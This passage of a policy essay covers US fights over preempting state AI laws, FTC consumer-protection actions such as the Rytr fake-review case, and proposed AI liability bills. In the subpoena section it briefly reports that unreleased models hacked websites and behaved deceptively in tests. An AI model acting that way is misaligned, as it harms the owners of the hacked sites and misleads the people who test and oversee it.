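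Some opponents made claims that the text doesn't support. Another Senate Commerce Committee document predicted that state limits on interest rates would be unenforceable against lenders who used AI, but a limit that applies to every lender looks like the kind of general law the House text spared. The text posed a much clearer danger to laws written specifically for AI.

The Byrd rule was an obstacle to the moratorium in the Senate. Republicans were using a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority, and the rule keeps out provisions whose effect on the budget is only incidental, as the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, explains. Cruz's version of 5 June therefore made the moratorium a condition of funds from BEAD, a federal broadband programme.

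The two parties disagreed about how much money was at stake. Cruz's committee said that only states that chose to take money from a new $500 million fund had to accept the "temporary pause", the new name for the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, believed the text put all $42 billion of the BEAD programme's funding at risk.

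An analysis from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee used Utah as an example. Utah had a $317 million allocation and a law requiring businesses to tell consumers when they were talking to an AI system. On Cantwell's reading, the state had to certify that it was complying with the pause before it could commit that money to broadband companies, even if it took nothing from the new fund. A separate Center for American Progress analysis notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the bill would create "a single national standard for AI". His statement gives her reading some support, because a condition that states could freely refuse would not have created a single standard.

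### The vote of 1 July

The opposition included groups that rarely campaign together. Cantwell's staff at the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) listed 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the AFL-CIO union federation and the American Economic Liberties Project. The American Economic Liberties Project had given SB 1047 only conditional support the year before, but it opposed the moratorium outright.

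Populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley joined them. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee defended her state's protections for children and for artists whose voices and likenesses AI can copy. According to The Markup (2025), dissenting Republicans warned about deepfake impersonations, lost jobs and the rights of state governments. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told The Texas Tribune (2025) that Texas would not be able to enforce its protections against AI-generated child pornography, and called Cruz's provision "federal overreach".

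Rand Paul of Kentucky, who had voted against Gail Slater's confirmation as antitrust chief, was also among the most ardent opponents of blocking state AI laws, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025). Libertarians who want less regulation of companies may also distrust a federal government that overrules the states, and on this issue they had to choose between the two concerns.

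On 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise. The pause would last five years, and states could keep laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image and likeness. But the new text required states to show that these laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to Axios (2025). Almost any law that restricts a product places some burden on its maker, so companies could have contested the laws the compromise was meant to save.

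Blackburn withdrew the next day. In a statement quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, she said the provision could let Big Tech continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal protections. She joined Cantwell, Maine Republican Susan Collins and Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against it.

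The margin exaggerates the agreement, because Cruz himself voted for the amendment. Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) found that at least four Republicans were on record against the proposal just before the vote. With the 47 senators in the Democratic caucus, four Republicans were just enough for a majority. The populists and their allies could therefore defeat the moratorium, but the vote did not show that most Republican senators wanted states to regulate AI.

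### Fifty sets of rules

The best argument for preemption is that each state can add its own fixed compliance cost, and fixed costs weigh most on small companies. Suppose each of the 50 states required every AI company to pay for a separate yearly assessment costing $50,000. A company operating nationwide would pay $2.5 million a year, which is 12.5% of revenue for a startup with $20 million in annual sales and 0.0125% for a company with $20 billion. A single national assessment at the same price would cost the startup 0.25% of its revenue.

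Another argument concerns who should decide. A large state's rules can shape a product for the whole country, because a developer may not want to build a separate version for California. Voters in Ohio, however, have no say in California's laws. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and that regulating interstate commerce was the federal government's job.

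Complying with several states' laws multiplies a company's work only if their requirements differ. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are similar enough that a company can do much of the work for both at once, and SB 53 requires little of startups. Differing state rules on chatbots, hiring tools or automated decisions are a bigger threat to startups because they can cover small companies as well as large ones.

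Opponents also argued in 2025 that Congress had no comparable law to replace the state laws. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous for public* makes the same objection to a later campaign by President Trump and Cruz. The moratorium would have saved startups money, but it might have left families whose children were harmed by chatbots without AI-specific protection for ten years.

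In a New York Times essay on 5 June 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress to write transparency rules for AI companies instead of freezing state regulation for a decade, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Anthropic joined progressives and populist conservatives in opposing the moratorium, while OpenAI's chief executive complained of the burden of state rules. But Amodei's alternative left open preempting state laws in exchange for a federal standard, and Anthropic later proposed such an exchange.

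### The executive order of December 2025

Republican leaders tried again that autumn and failed again. Reports emerged on 17 November that House leaders were considering putting preemption in the annual defence bill, according to Alvarez (2025) of the Center for American Progress. Trump called for "one Federal Standard" the next day. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, acknowledged that the idea was controversial and said the White House was looking for a version that "preserves states' rights", according to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a ‘fundamental infrastructure’ for every company*.

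Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December he signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state law by decree, so the order relied on agencies that could challenge the laws or make them costly to keep:

- The Justice Department was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of state laws it considered too burdensome.
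- States with such laws could lose some broadband money and other federal grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. The proposal was to exempt state laws on child safety, among others, which partly addressed Blackburn's objection.

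A draft of the order, leaked in November, blamed "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for state AI laws, including those in California and Colorado. Colorado's law was a poor example because it addressed discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, a long-standing progressive concern that has little to do with fear of catastrophe.

The task force nevertheless had its first success in Colorado. On 9 April 2026, X.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the state's law. According to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung 2026), the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court blocked enforcement three days after that, and state lawmakers advanced a narrower replacement. Musk had supported SB 1047 in 2024, so his company's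 lawsuit was not part of a general campaign against state AI laws. Because Colorado agreed to pause enforcement, the outcome is weak evidence of whether a judge would have struck down the law after a full contest.

Jung, the TechFreedom lawyer who had praised the FTC's post on open-weight models, wants preemption but thinks lawsuits are a poor way to get it. He notes that each suit can deal with only one law, that the plaintiff must prove the law unconstitutional, and that the Justice Department would find it harder to sue without a private company. He welcomed the administration's return to Congress in March 2026, when the White House published a framework asking for a federal law to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens".

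The order also divided Republicans. The White House directly pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Blackburn released her own federal framework, covering consumer safety, children, platform liability and intellectual property. She was willing to accept national rules only if they included the protections she had defended in Tennessee.

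### The federal bills of 2026

By the summer of 2026, members of both parties were drafting bills that combined preemption of state AI laws with federal safety duties. This answered the objection that nothing would replace the state laws. The debate shifted to how much state law Congress should override and whether the proposed federal rules were strong enough to justify it.

| Proposal | State laws overridden | Federal rules in return | Status |
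| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House moratorium | Most AI-specific laws, for ten years | None | Removed by the Senate, July 2025 |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Rules on developing AI models, for three years | Measures on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and other matters | Published for discussion, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Laws on frontier AI | Checks by evaluators who must meet federal standards | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
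| Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill | State AI laws; exact scope unpublished | A duty of care and a power to block models | Talks stalled, September 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Checks by self-certified evaluators and court orders in emergencies | Not introduced; revision promised, October 2026 |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft AI regulation bill on 4 June. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes opposition from industry, labour and civil society, including activists on the left and right who wanted to keep state rules. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter".

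LawAI, a legal research group concerned with AI safety, called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month.

These bills would help startups less than supporters of preemption suggest. The FRONTIER Act would override laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mainly burden large developers, so Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would get most of the relief. It would leave child safety laws and various others in place, and a startup that makes a companion chatbot for teenagers would still face different rules in different states.

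### The Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune bill

In the Senate, Cruz and Thune negotiated with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. At one point disagreements with Anthropic put an agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl report summarised by the news service Newsquawk. Anthropic wanted the bill to require companies to disclose their systems' risks to the public, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to block models.

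The talks gained urgency in September, when a researcher resigning from Anthropic warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that people following the talks saw the bill as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. It would reportedly require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, a decision the company could challenge in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would override state AI laws and that the main dispute was over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on them.

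Cantwell, whose position on the committee gave her objections weight, raised concerns about the talks that same week. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the two parties had not agreed on a bill and the committee could consider one only in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the new Congress in January. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, still described compulsory testing before release as an idea policymakers had floated.

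### Anthropic's draft

In June 2026, Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). The draft bill that Politico published on 16 October showed what the company was prepared to present to congressional offices.

Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and the evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The department would need a federal court order to stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider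 how the order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

The draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting by frontier developers. These include SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law that will require independent audits. It would leave state laws on child safety and civil rights in place. The draft resembles the FRONTIER Act in these respects, but it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

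It also offered less in return. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what made a model safe. If the technology changed, only Congress could strengthen the rules, because the states would no longer be able to.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft's purpose but not all of its wording. In a statement Mowshowitz reprints, he said preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and should come in exchange for a national policy stronger and broader than the states can achieve. He promised a revision to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also noted that some members of Congress would hesitate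 to support any safety law that did not limit state regulation.

Cimino's last point is a serious argument for compromise, since a federal law with some preemption may protect people better than a stalled bill with none. But the argument holds only if the federal law is strong, and Mowshowitz replied that this draft was nowhere near the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had said it would require. The comparison with Illinois supports him, because the draft would replace audits required by state law with checks by evaluators whose quality the government could not control.

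The draft looks more like the capture that AI Now describes than the kind Marc Andreessen fears, because its rules are weak. But commercial interest may not fully explain it. In June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and officials lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. After that, Anthropic had reason to want a judge to check the department's power, even if it sincerely wanted safety rules.

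Anthropic and TechFreedom both want Congress to override some state AI laws, though Anthropic also wants safety duties that many libertarians consider unnecessary. Cantwell and Roy, who agree on little else, both resisted the deals offered in 2026. Meanwhile, states are adding rules that Congress would have to override. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that California will soon begin to designate and oversee independent organisations that verify AI risks. Anthropic's draft would leave that verification to evaluators who certify themselves.

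## Consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission

The fight over preemption was mostly about laws written specifically for AI. General consumer protection law already applied to chatbots, and people who distrusted AI safety rules often said they preferred it. As chair of the FTC, Lina Khan insisted that AI is not exempt from existing law. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, who opposed SB 1047, likewise wanted the FTC to use its existing powers to address misuse of open-weight models. But this agreement did not settle the extent of those powers, and in September 2024 the agency's five commissioners split over that question in a case about a writing tool.

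### Unfair and deceptive practices

The FTC's main consumer protection power comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) explains that a company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning important to their decisions. The FTC need not prove that any particular person was misled. The test for unfairness weighs substantial and unavoidable injury against any benefits, and it also covers a practice that is only "likely to cause" such injury.

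Neither test requires a company to get approval before it sells a product. The FTC usually acts after the sale, and it can apply the same tests to a chatbot company as to a used-car dealer.

In February 2024, staff at Khan's FTC warned AI companies that changing their terms of service retroactively could be unfair or deceptive. For example, a messaging app might promise not to share its customers' messages, then quietly rewrite its privacy policy two years later so that it can train an AI model on them. Customers would have written their earlier messages relying on the original promise.

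Voice cloning raised a harder problem, because the impersonator is usually not the company that made the software. In 2024 the FTC adopted a rule against impersonating a government body or a business, which would cover a criminal who uses a cloned voice to pose as a bank. Ferguson recounts that the agency had first proposed to penalise anyone who supplied the means of impersonation too. Commenters warned that this would punish suppliers who did not know what their customers were doing. The FTC dropped the provision and proposed a narrower one that would make a supplier liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone would use its product for impersonation.

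### Operation AI Comply

On 25 September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases against companies that had used AI, or claims about AI, to mislead people.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DoNotPay | It sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the chatbot matched a human lawyer | 5–0 |
| Ascend Ecom | It promised income from online shops run with AI tools, and defrauded consumers of at least $25 million | 5–0 |
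| Ecommerce Empire Builders | It promised big profits from "AI-powered" shops that cost as much as $35,000 | 5–0 |
| FBA Machine | It guaranteed income from shops that used AI to set prices, and cost consumers more than $15.9 million | 5–0 |
| Rytr | It sold a tool that could write unlimited false reviews | 3–2 |

In each of the four unanimous cases, the FTC accused a seller of misleading its own customers. AI was part of the sales pitch, and the agency could have brought much the same case against the seller of a worthless training course. Ferguson, one of the two Republican commissioners, wrote separately to support the complaint against DoNotPay, which agreed to pay $193,000.

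Rytr had not lied to its customers. The FTC's objection was that its customers could use the product to lie to other people.

### The case against Rytr

Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 functions, such as drafting emails, blog posts and story plots. From April 2021, one function generated testimonials and reviews. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a user chose a language and a tone, such as "critical" or "convincing", and typed a few keywords. A subscriber who paid $29 a month could generate unlimited text.

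The tool made up details. When a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", it produced a review in which a thrilled dog owner said their pet now smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another user asked about a roof inspection and got a review by a supposed roofer who had been hiring the company for more than two years.

The FTC also had Rytr's usage records. Twenty-four subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 39,200 in December 2022, about 1,260 a day, for "replica" designer handbags and watches. Another generated more than 83,000 for packing and moving services.

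One of the agency's two charges was that Rytr had supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. This theory goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that falsely labelled its goods as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, since the shops that bought the goods knew the labels were false. The Court still held the company responsible for giving the shops the means to defraud their customers.

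The FTC's other charge was unfairness, alleging that Rytr's review tool had little or no legitimate use and was likely to flood the market with fake reviews that shoppers could not tell from real ones. The FTC said honest businesses would lose sales to dishonest ones. Rytr settled by agreeing not to sell any service dedicated to generating reviews.

### Ferguson and Holyoak's dissents

Ferguson argued that the FTC had stretched the 1922 theory too far. The agency had traditionally used it against products that were inherently deceptive or had no purpose except breaking the law, such as punch boards custom-made for illegal lotteries. It had also applied the theory to people who wrote misleading sales material for others to repeat, such as the organisers of pyramid schemes. Rytr's tool could help honest customers write true reviews as well as produce false ones.

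Ferguson thought the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the person it supplied would use the product to break the law. He cited a clockmaker that licensed its famous trademark, learned that the licensee was misleading buyers with it, and did nothing. Without such a requirement, he wrote, the FTC could go after the makers of pencils, paper and smartphones. He drew a similar point from a copyright case in which the Supreme Court refused to hold the maker of Betamax video recorders liable for illegal copying because people could also use the machines lawfully.

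He also thought it was too early to regulate AI aggressively. He believed that both "doomsayers" and promoters were exaggerating, and that ignorance about the technology was "a reason to stay our hand".

Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican, concentrated on the unfairness charge. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, noted that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted any of the drafts, and argued that it had also ignored the tool's benefits. For example, a dog owner might read the invented line about shedding, remember that the shampoo had made her own dog shed more, and correct the draft. Her review would then be more informative than one she wrote unaided. Holyoak added that the FTC should not use settlements to establish theories that a court would probably reject, because other companies read the settlements and change their behaviour.

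The dissenters were right about the missing evidence, but the volume of reviews is hard to reconcile with their view that customers were honest people who wanted help with wording. One subscriber generated 39,200 reviews of replica handbags in a month, too many to be sincere opinions. Holyoak granted in a footnote that some of these drafts seemed likely to have been fake if anyone used them. Another subscriber, who had signed up with a business email address, generated thousands of reviews of a business with the same name. The FTC might have argued, on Ferguson's own standard, that Rytr had reason to know what this customer was doing, but it did not allege that Rytr knew or should have known.

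The commissioners disagreed over whether the government may penalise a toolmaker for what users could do with its tool, without proof that they did it. Khan's majority thought it could if the tool had almost no honest use and harm was likely. The statute supports this view, because the words "likely to cause" let the FTC act before an injury happens. The dissenters would normally have required evidence about what the toolmaker knew, but Ferguson said he might have supported the case without it if the tool had no legitimate use.

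Suppose a company learns from an anonymous survey that 100 of its 1,000 customers post fake reviews, but not which ones. The majority's approach would let the FTC weigh the harm done by the 100 against the benefit to the other 900 and perhaps ban the company's tool. Under Ferguson's test, the company would probably escape liability because it has no reason to suspect any particular customer. His test protects honest innovators, but it may also reward companies that avoid looking closely at their own records, a problem that the phrase "reason to know" reduces but does not eliminate.

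### The decision to set the order aside

The FTC finalized the settlement in December 2024, again by a 3–2 vote. A month later, Donald Trump took office and made Ferguson chair.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review investigations begun under President Biden to ensure that they did not advance "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation" (quoted in Arnold & Porter, *America's AI Action Plan*, 2025). It also told the agency to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation.

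The FTC cancelled the Rytr order on 22 December 2025 with the company's consent. According to Inside Privacy, this was the agency's first action under the plan. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports that only two of the five commissioner seats were filled by then, by Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely adopts the two dissents. It finds that the agency alleged no published review and no knowledge on Rytr's part, made no serious attempt to weigh the tool's benefits, and so never alleged facts that would amount to a violation. An order that corrected no violation could not protect consumers, so any burden it placed on AI was undue. Christopher Mufarrige, director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that condemning a technology for its possible misuse was "inconsistent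 with the law and ordered liberty" (Fox Rothschild 2026).

Ferguson had made these arguments before Trump won the election, and the Action Plan gave him an occasion to act on them. The decision probably mattered more as a signal than for its effect on Rytr, which had stopped offering the review function by September 2024.

The advocacy group Consumer Reports (2024), by contrast, argued in its comment on the original settlement that fake reviews persist because violators, including the platforms that tolerate or facilitate such reviews, face so few consequences. The FTC can still pursue businesses that post fake reviews, but it would have to find each business, while a case against the toolmaker could stop many at once.

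In 2025 the agency also removed several posts about AI that it had published under Khan, including the 2024 post on open-weight models and a January 2025 post about the risk of consumer harm from AI. Removing the post on consumer harm seems consistent with the new priorities, but removing the one on open-weight models is puzzling, because the AI Action Plan itself encouraged such models.

### What the FTC kept

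Ferguson's FTC kept pursuing AI cases. In the Rytr decision, it promised to keep holding companies accountable when they use AI to break the law or deceive people about what their AI can do. It cited the final order against DoNotPay as an example. That order alone is weak evidence of continuity because it dates from 17 January 2025, when Khan was still chair, but a legal analysis published on Mondaq a year after Operation AI Comply began found that the new leadership was continuing the operation.

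In September 2025 the FTC also opened its own inquiry into chatbots that act as companions for children and teenagers, sending letters to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Fortune (2025) reports that the agency wanted to know how the companies had evaluated the chatbots' safety, how they limited children's use and any harmful effects, and what they told users and parents. The FTC used its power to demand information for a study without first accusing anyone of breaking the law.

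Child safety still has support on both sides, and even the main 2026 proposals to override state AI laws exempted state protections for children. Populist conservatives and progressives can support such protections for different reasons. Conservatives can see a chatbot company as coming between parents and their children, while progressives can see it as profiting from users too young to resist. The usual free-market reply, that buyers can judge a product for themselves, is much weaker when the user is 12. This also matters legally because a practice is unfair only if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.

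Other consumer cases require the left and right to agree on which harms count, and they often disagree. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that give ideologically slanted answers (FTC, 2026). The agency reasoned that consumers expect an AI system to aim at the truth, so a developer that secretly steers the system's answers towards an ideological goal may be deceiving them.

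The FTC's proposal mainly targeted Colorado's AI law. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026), the FTC objected that the original law gave companies a broad duty to avoid output that might affect groups unequally, and that the revised law could make them liable for their customers' discrimination. A developer that changed its system's answers to comply, without telling users, might violate Section 5. Under the proposal, some ways of preventing the discrimination that worries progressives could count as consumer fraud.

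The proposal is consistent with Ferguson's dissent in one respect, since the developer would be misleading its own users, but it is harder to reconcile with his other arguments. In 2024 he had written that Congress had not given the FTC the power to regulate AI and that the Rytr case endangered free speech, but now he wanted the agency to judge whether a chatbot's answers were ideologically distorted. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined others in asking the FTC to withdraw the proposal (EFF, 2026). They argued that it would violate the First Amendment by making the agency an arbiter of accuracy, and that the FTC could not override state laws that Congress had left in place. They also feared that such a vague standard would let officials informally pressure AI developers.

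### The libertarian objection

Libertarians have reason to dislike both Khan's and Ferguson's use of Section 5. The words "unfair" and "deceptive" are broad, and a company may settle a weak case because fighting it costs more. Whoever wins the next election can apply the same words to different conduct. Khan's majority used them against a writing tool, and less than two years later Ferguson's majority proposed using them against ideological bias. Many libertarians would confine the FTC to plain fraud, of which the DoNotPay case is a fair example. That limit would leave the FTC little room to act against a dangerous product that is honestly described.

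They object to child safety rules because these also restrict adults and replace parents' judgement. A chatbot company can't treat children differently unless it knows which users are children, so a strict age limit may force every user to prove their age. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank that is not libertarian, makes a partly similar case. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and criticises many for copying age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans from social media policy, where they had not worked. Ambrose prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms.

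Parental controls leave decisions to families, but they help least where parents don't know that a child is using a companion chatbot. A rule that applied to every user, such as the suicide hotline requirement in the New York proposal, would not require an age check, but it would still be a mandate of the kind libertarians resist.

### The subpoenas of October 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the FTC was using consumer law to investigate AI safety. On 14 October it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic after a series of incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The agency also planned to make senior executives testify. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, whose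 article *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) dates the start of the investigation to that summer.

Ferguson, who had urged restraint two years earlier, now agreed that companies should not release unsafe AI systems. He also co-chaired the president's new Super Intelligence Force, which had just told the whole industry to report incidents immediately.

His objection in the Rytr case does not obviously apply here, because the companies were running the models themselves and no customer stood between them and the harm. A general charge of unfairness could still be hard to prove, because it requires showing an injury to consumers, and the owner of a hacked website may never have bought anything from OpenAI or Anthropic. A deception case would be simpler if the companies had overstated their safeguards to customers, which may be why the FTC asked for marketing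 materials.

A group of state attorneys general took that approach on the day the subpoenas went out, suing OpenAI under consumer protection laws for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. A developer that had promised less about safety would be harder to sue on this ground, even if its product were more dangerous.

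## Who pays when AI causes harm

The state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 acted for the public, but liability law lets injured people sue for themselves. It has supporters in several of the camps that distrust safety rules. Senator Josh Hawley suggested it in 2023 as an alternative to a new agency, and Lina Khan counts it among the laws that already apply to AI. People disagree about how easily an injured person should be able to win, and whether lawsuits should replace regulation or accompany it.

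### Negligence, strict liability and safe harbours

To win a negligence case, an injured person must prove that a developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot to teenagers without testing how it responds when a user mentions suicide, although its competitors all do. If the chatbot encourages a boy to hurt himself, his parents can argue that a careful company would have run the tests. A company that had run them and fixed the problems it found would have a good defence.

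Under strict product liability, a maker cannot avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable care. The injured person must still prove that the product had a dangerous defect and that the defect caused the harm. If an AI system that calculates insulin doses harms a patient by recommending ten times the right amount, the maker has to pay, even if no reasonable test would have found the flaw. The usual justification is that the maker can spread the cost over all its customers, while the patient cannot.

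A safe harbour protects a company from being sued if it meets certain conditions. For example, a law might protect the maker of an AI system that reads X-rays if the maker publishes the system's known weaknesses. A patient whose doctor ignored a published warning could then sue the doctor but not the maker.

Hawley introduced two AI bills in the same week of September 2025, one on liability after someone is hurt and one on approval before a product goes on sale. The AI LEAD Act, which he wrote with Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, would let injured people sue. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) describes the other, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Richard Blumenthal. That bill would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to the Energy Department for testing before deployment, and would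 fine those who did not comply $1 million a day.

Under the AI LEAD Act, a startup could release its product immediately with whatever precautions it chose, and a court would examine those precautions only if someone sued. Under the other bill, the developer of an advanced system would have to wait before releasing it. Liability can still influence a company before anyone is hurt if the company expects to pay damages for its mistakes. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, Durbin predicts that the threat of lawsuits will "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind".

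### The AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act

Two Senate bills are based on the premise that nobody can predict who will pay when AI causes harm. The *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would give injured people a federal right to sue. The *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had introduced three months earlier, would limit developers' liability through a safe harbour.

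| Clause | AI LEAD Act | RISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People affected | Anyone harmed by an AI system | Clients of licensed professionals who use AI |
| Developer's liability | Careless design or warnings, broken promises about the product, and dangerous defects regardless of care | None for errors, if the developer meets the conditions and was not reckless |
| Disclosure | Reasonable instructions and warnings | A public model card and model specification, plus guidance for professionals |
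| Liability of the business or professional using the system | For substantial modification or intentional misuse, or in place of a developer that cannot pay | No change |
| Contract terms | Developers cannot make customers waive their rights | No provision |
| State law | States can pass stronger protections | Overrides state claims that the immunity covers |
| Start date | Covers harm from before the law passed | Covers conduct from 1 December 2025 |

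The AI LEAD Act defines an AI system so broadly that the bill would cover most software that makes predictions or recommendations. Unlike California's SB 53, it has no exemption for small companies. Harm includes financial loss and emotional distress as well as injury and death. A product's "design" includes the choice of training data and any "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not escape liability by arguing that it never intended its model to learn to hack.

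To show that a design was careless, a claimant must usually prove that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative. The parents in the chatbot example might point to a rival product that ends such conversations and displays a hotline number. They would not need an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill requires proof of an alternative for negligence claims but does not clearly require it for strict liability claims, which might therefore be easier for many claimants to prove.

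The bill would also give injured people some help with evidence. Even the developer of a neural network usually cannot identify which part of it produced a bad answer. In a negligence case, a court could infer a defect without identifying it, if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and did not result solely from something else. Compliance with a safety regulation would count in a developer's favour, but the developer could still lose. Courts would presume that a risk was not obvious to users under 18.

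Hawley compares AI to a toy car. When a defective toy car injures a child, the parents can sue the maker, and in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* he asks, "Why should AI be treated any differently?" One reason might be that defects are harder to define in a chatbot than in a toy whose wheel comes off. A court would have to decide whether one dangerous answer in ten million conversations makes a chatbot defective, even though it may be safer than any competitor.

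*Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, by the law firm Leake Andersson, describes the AI LEAD Act as a safety net of minimal protection. Legislators in all 50 states introduced AI bills in 2025, and 38 states enacted about 100 measures. The Act would override state laws only where they conflict with it, so companies could still face different liability rules in different states.

The RISE Act covers much less. It would protect a developer only from claims over errors that occur when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses its product to serve a client. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, from Senator Lummis's office, argues for the bill on the grounds that developers now face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that liability standards differ from state to state.

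To qualify, a developer must publish a model card, which describes the system's training data, tests, limits and safeguards. It must also publish the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, including hidden prompts and the guidance it gives people who rate the system's answers during training. It may withhold trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each omission in writing. After releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way for the product to fail, it has 30 days to update the documents. A developer that misses the deadline loses its protection for harm that the delay causes.

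These conditions require more than most developers now disclose, and a small company could meet them for less than the cost of defending a malpractice suit. But a model card must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so large companies could raise the standard without lobbying. If Google and OpenAI began to publish 200-page cards, a startup might have to do the same or lose its protection.

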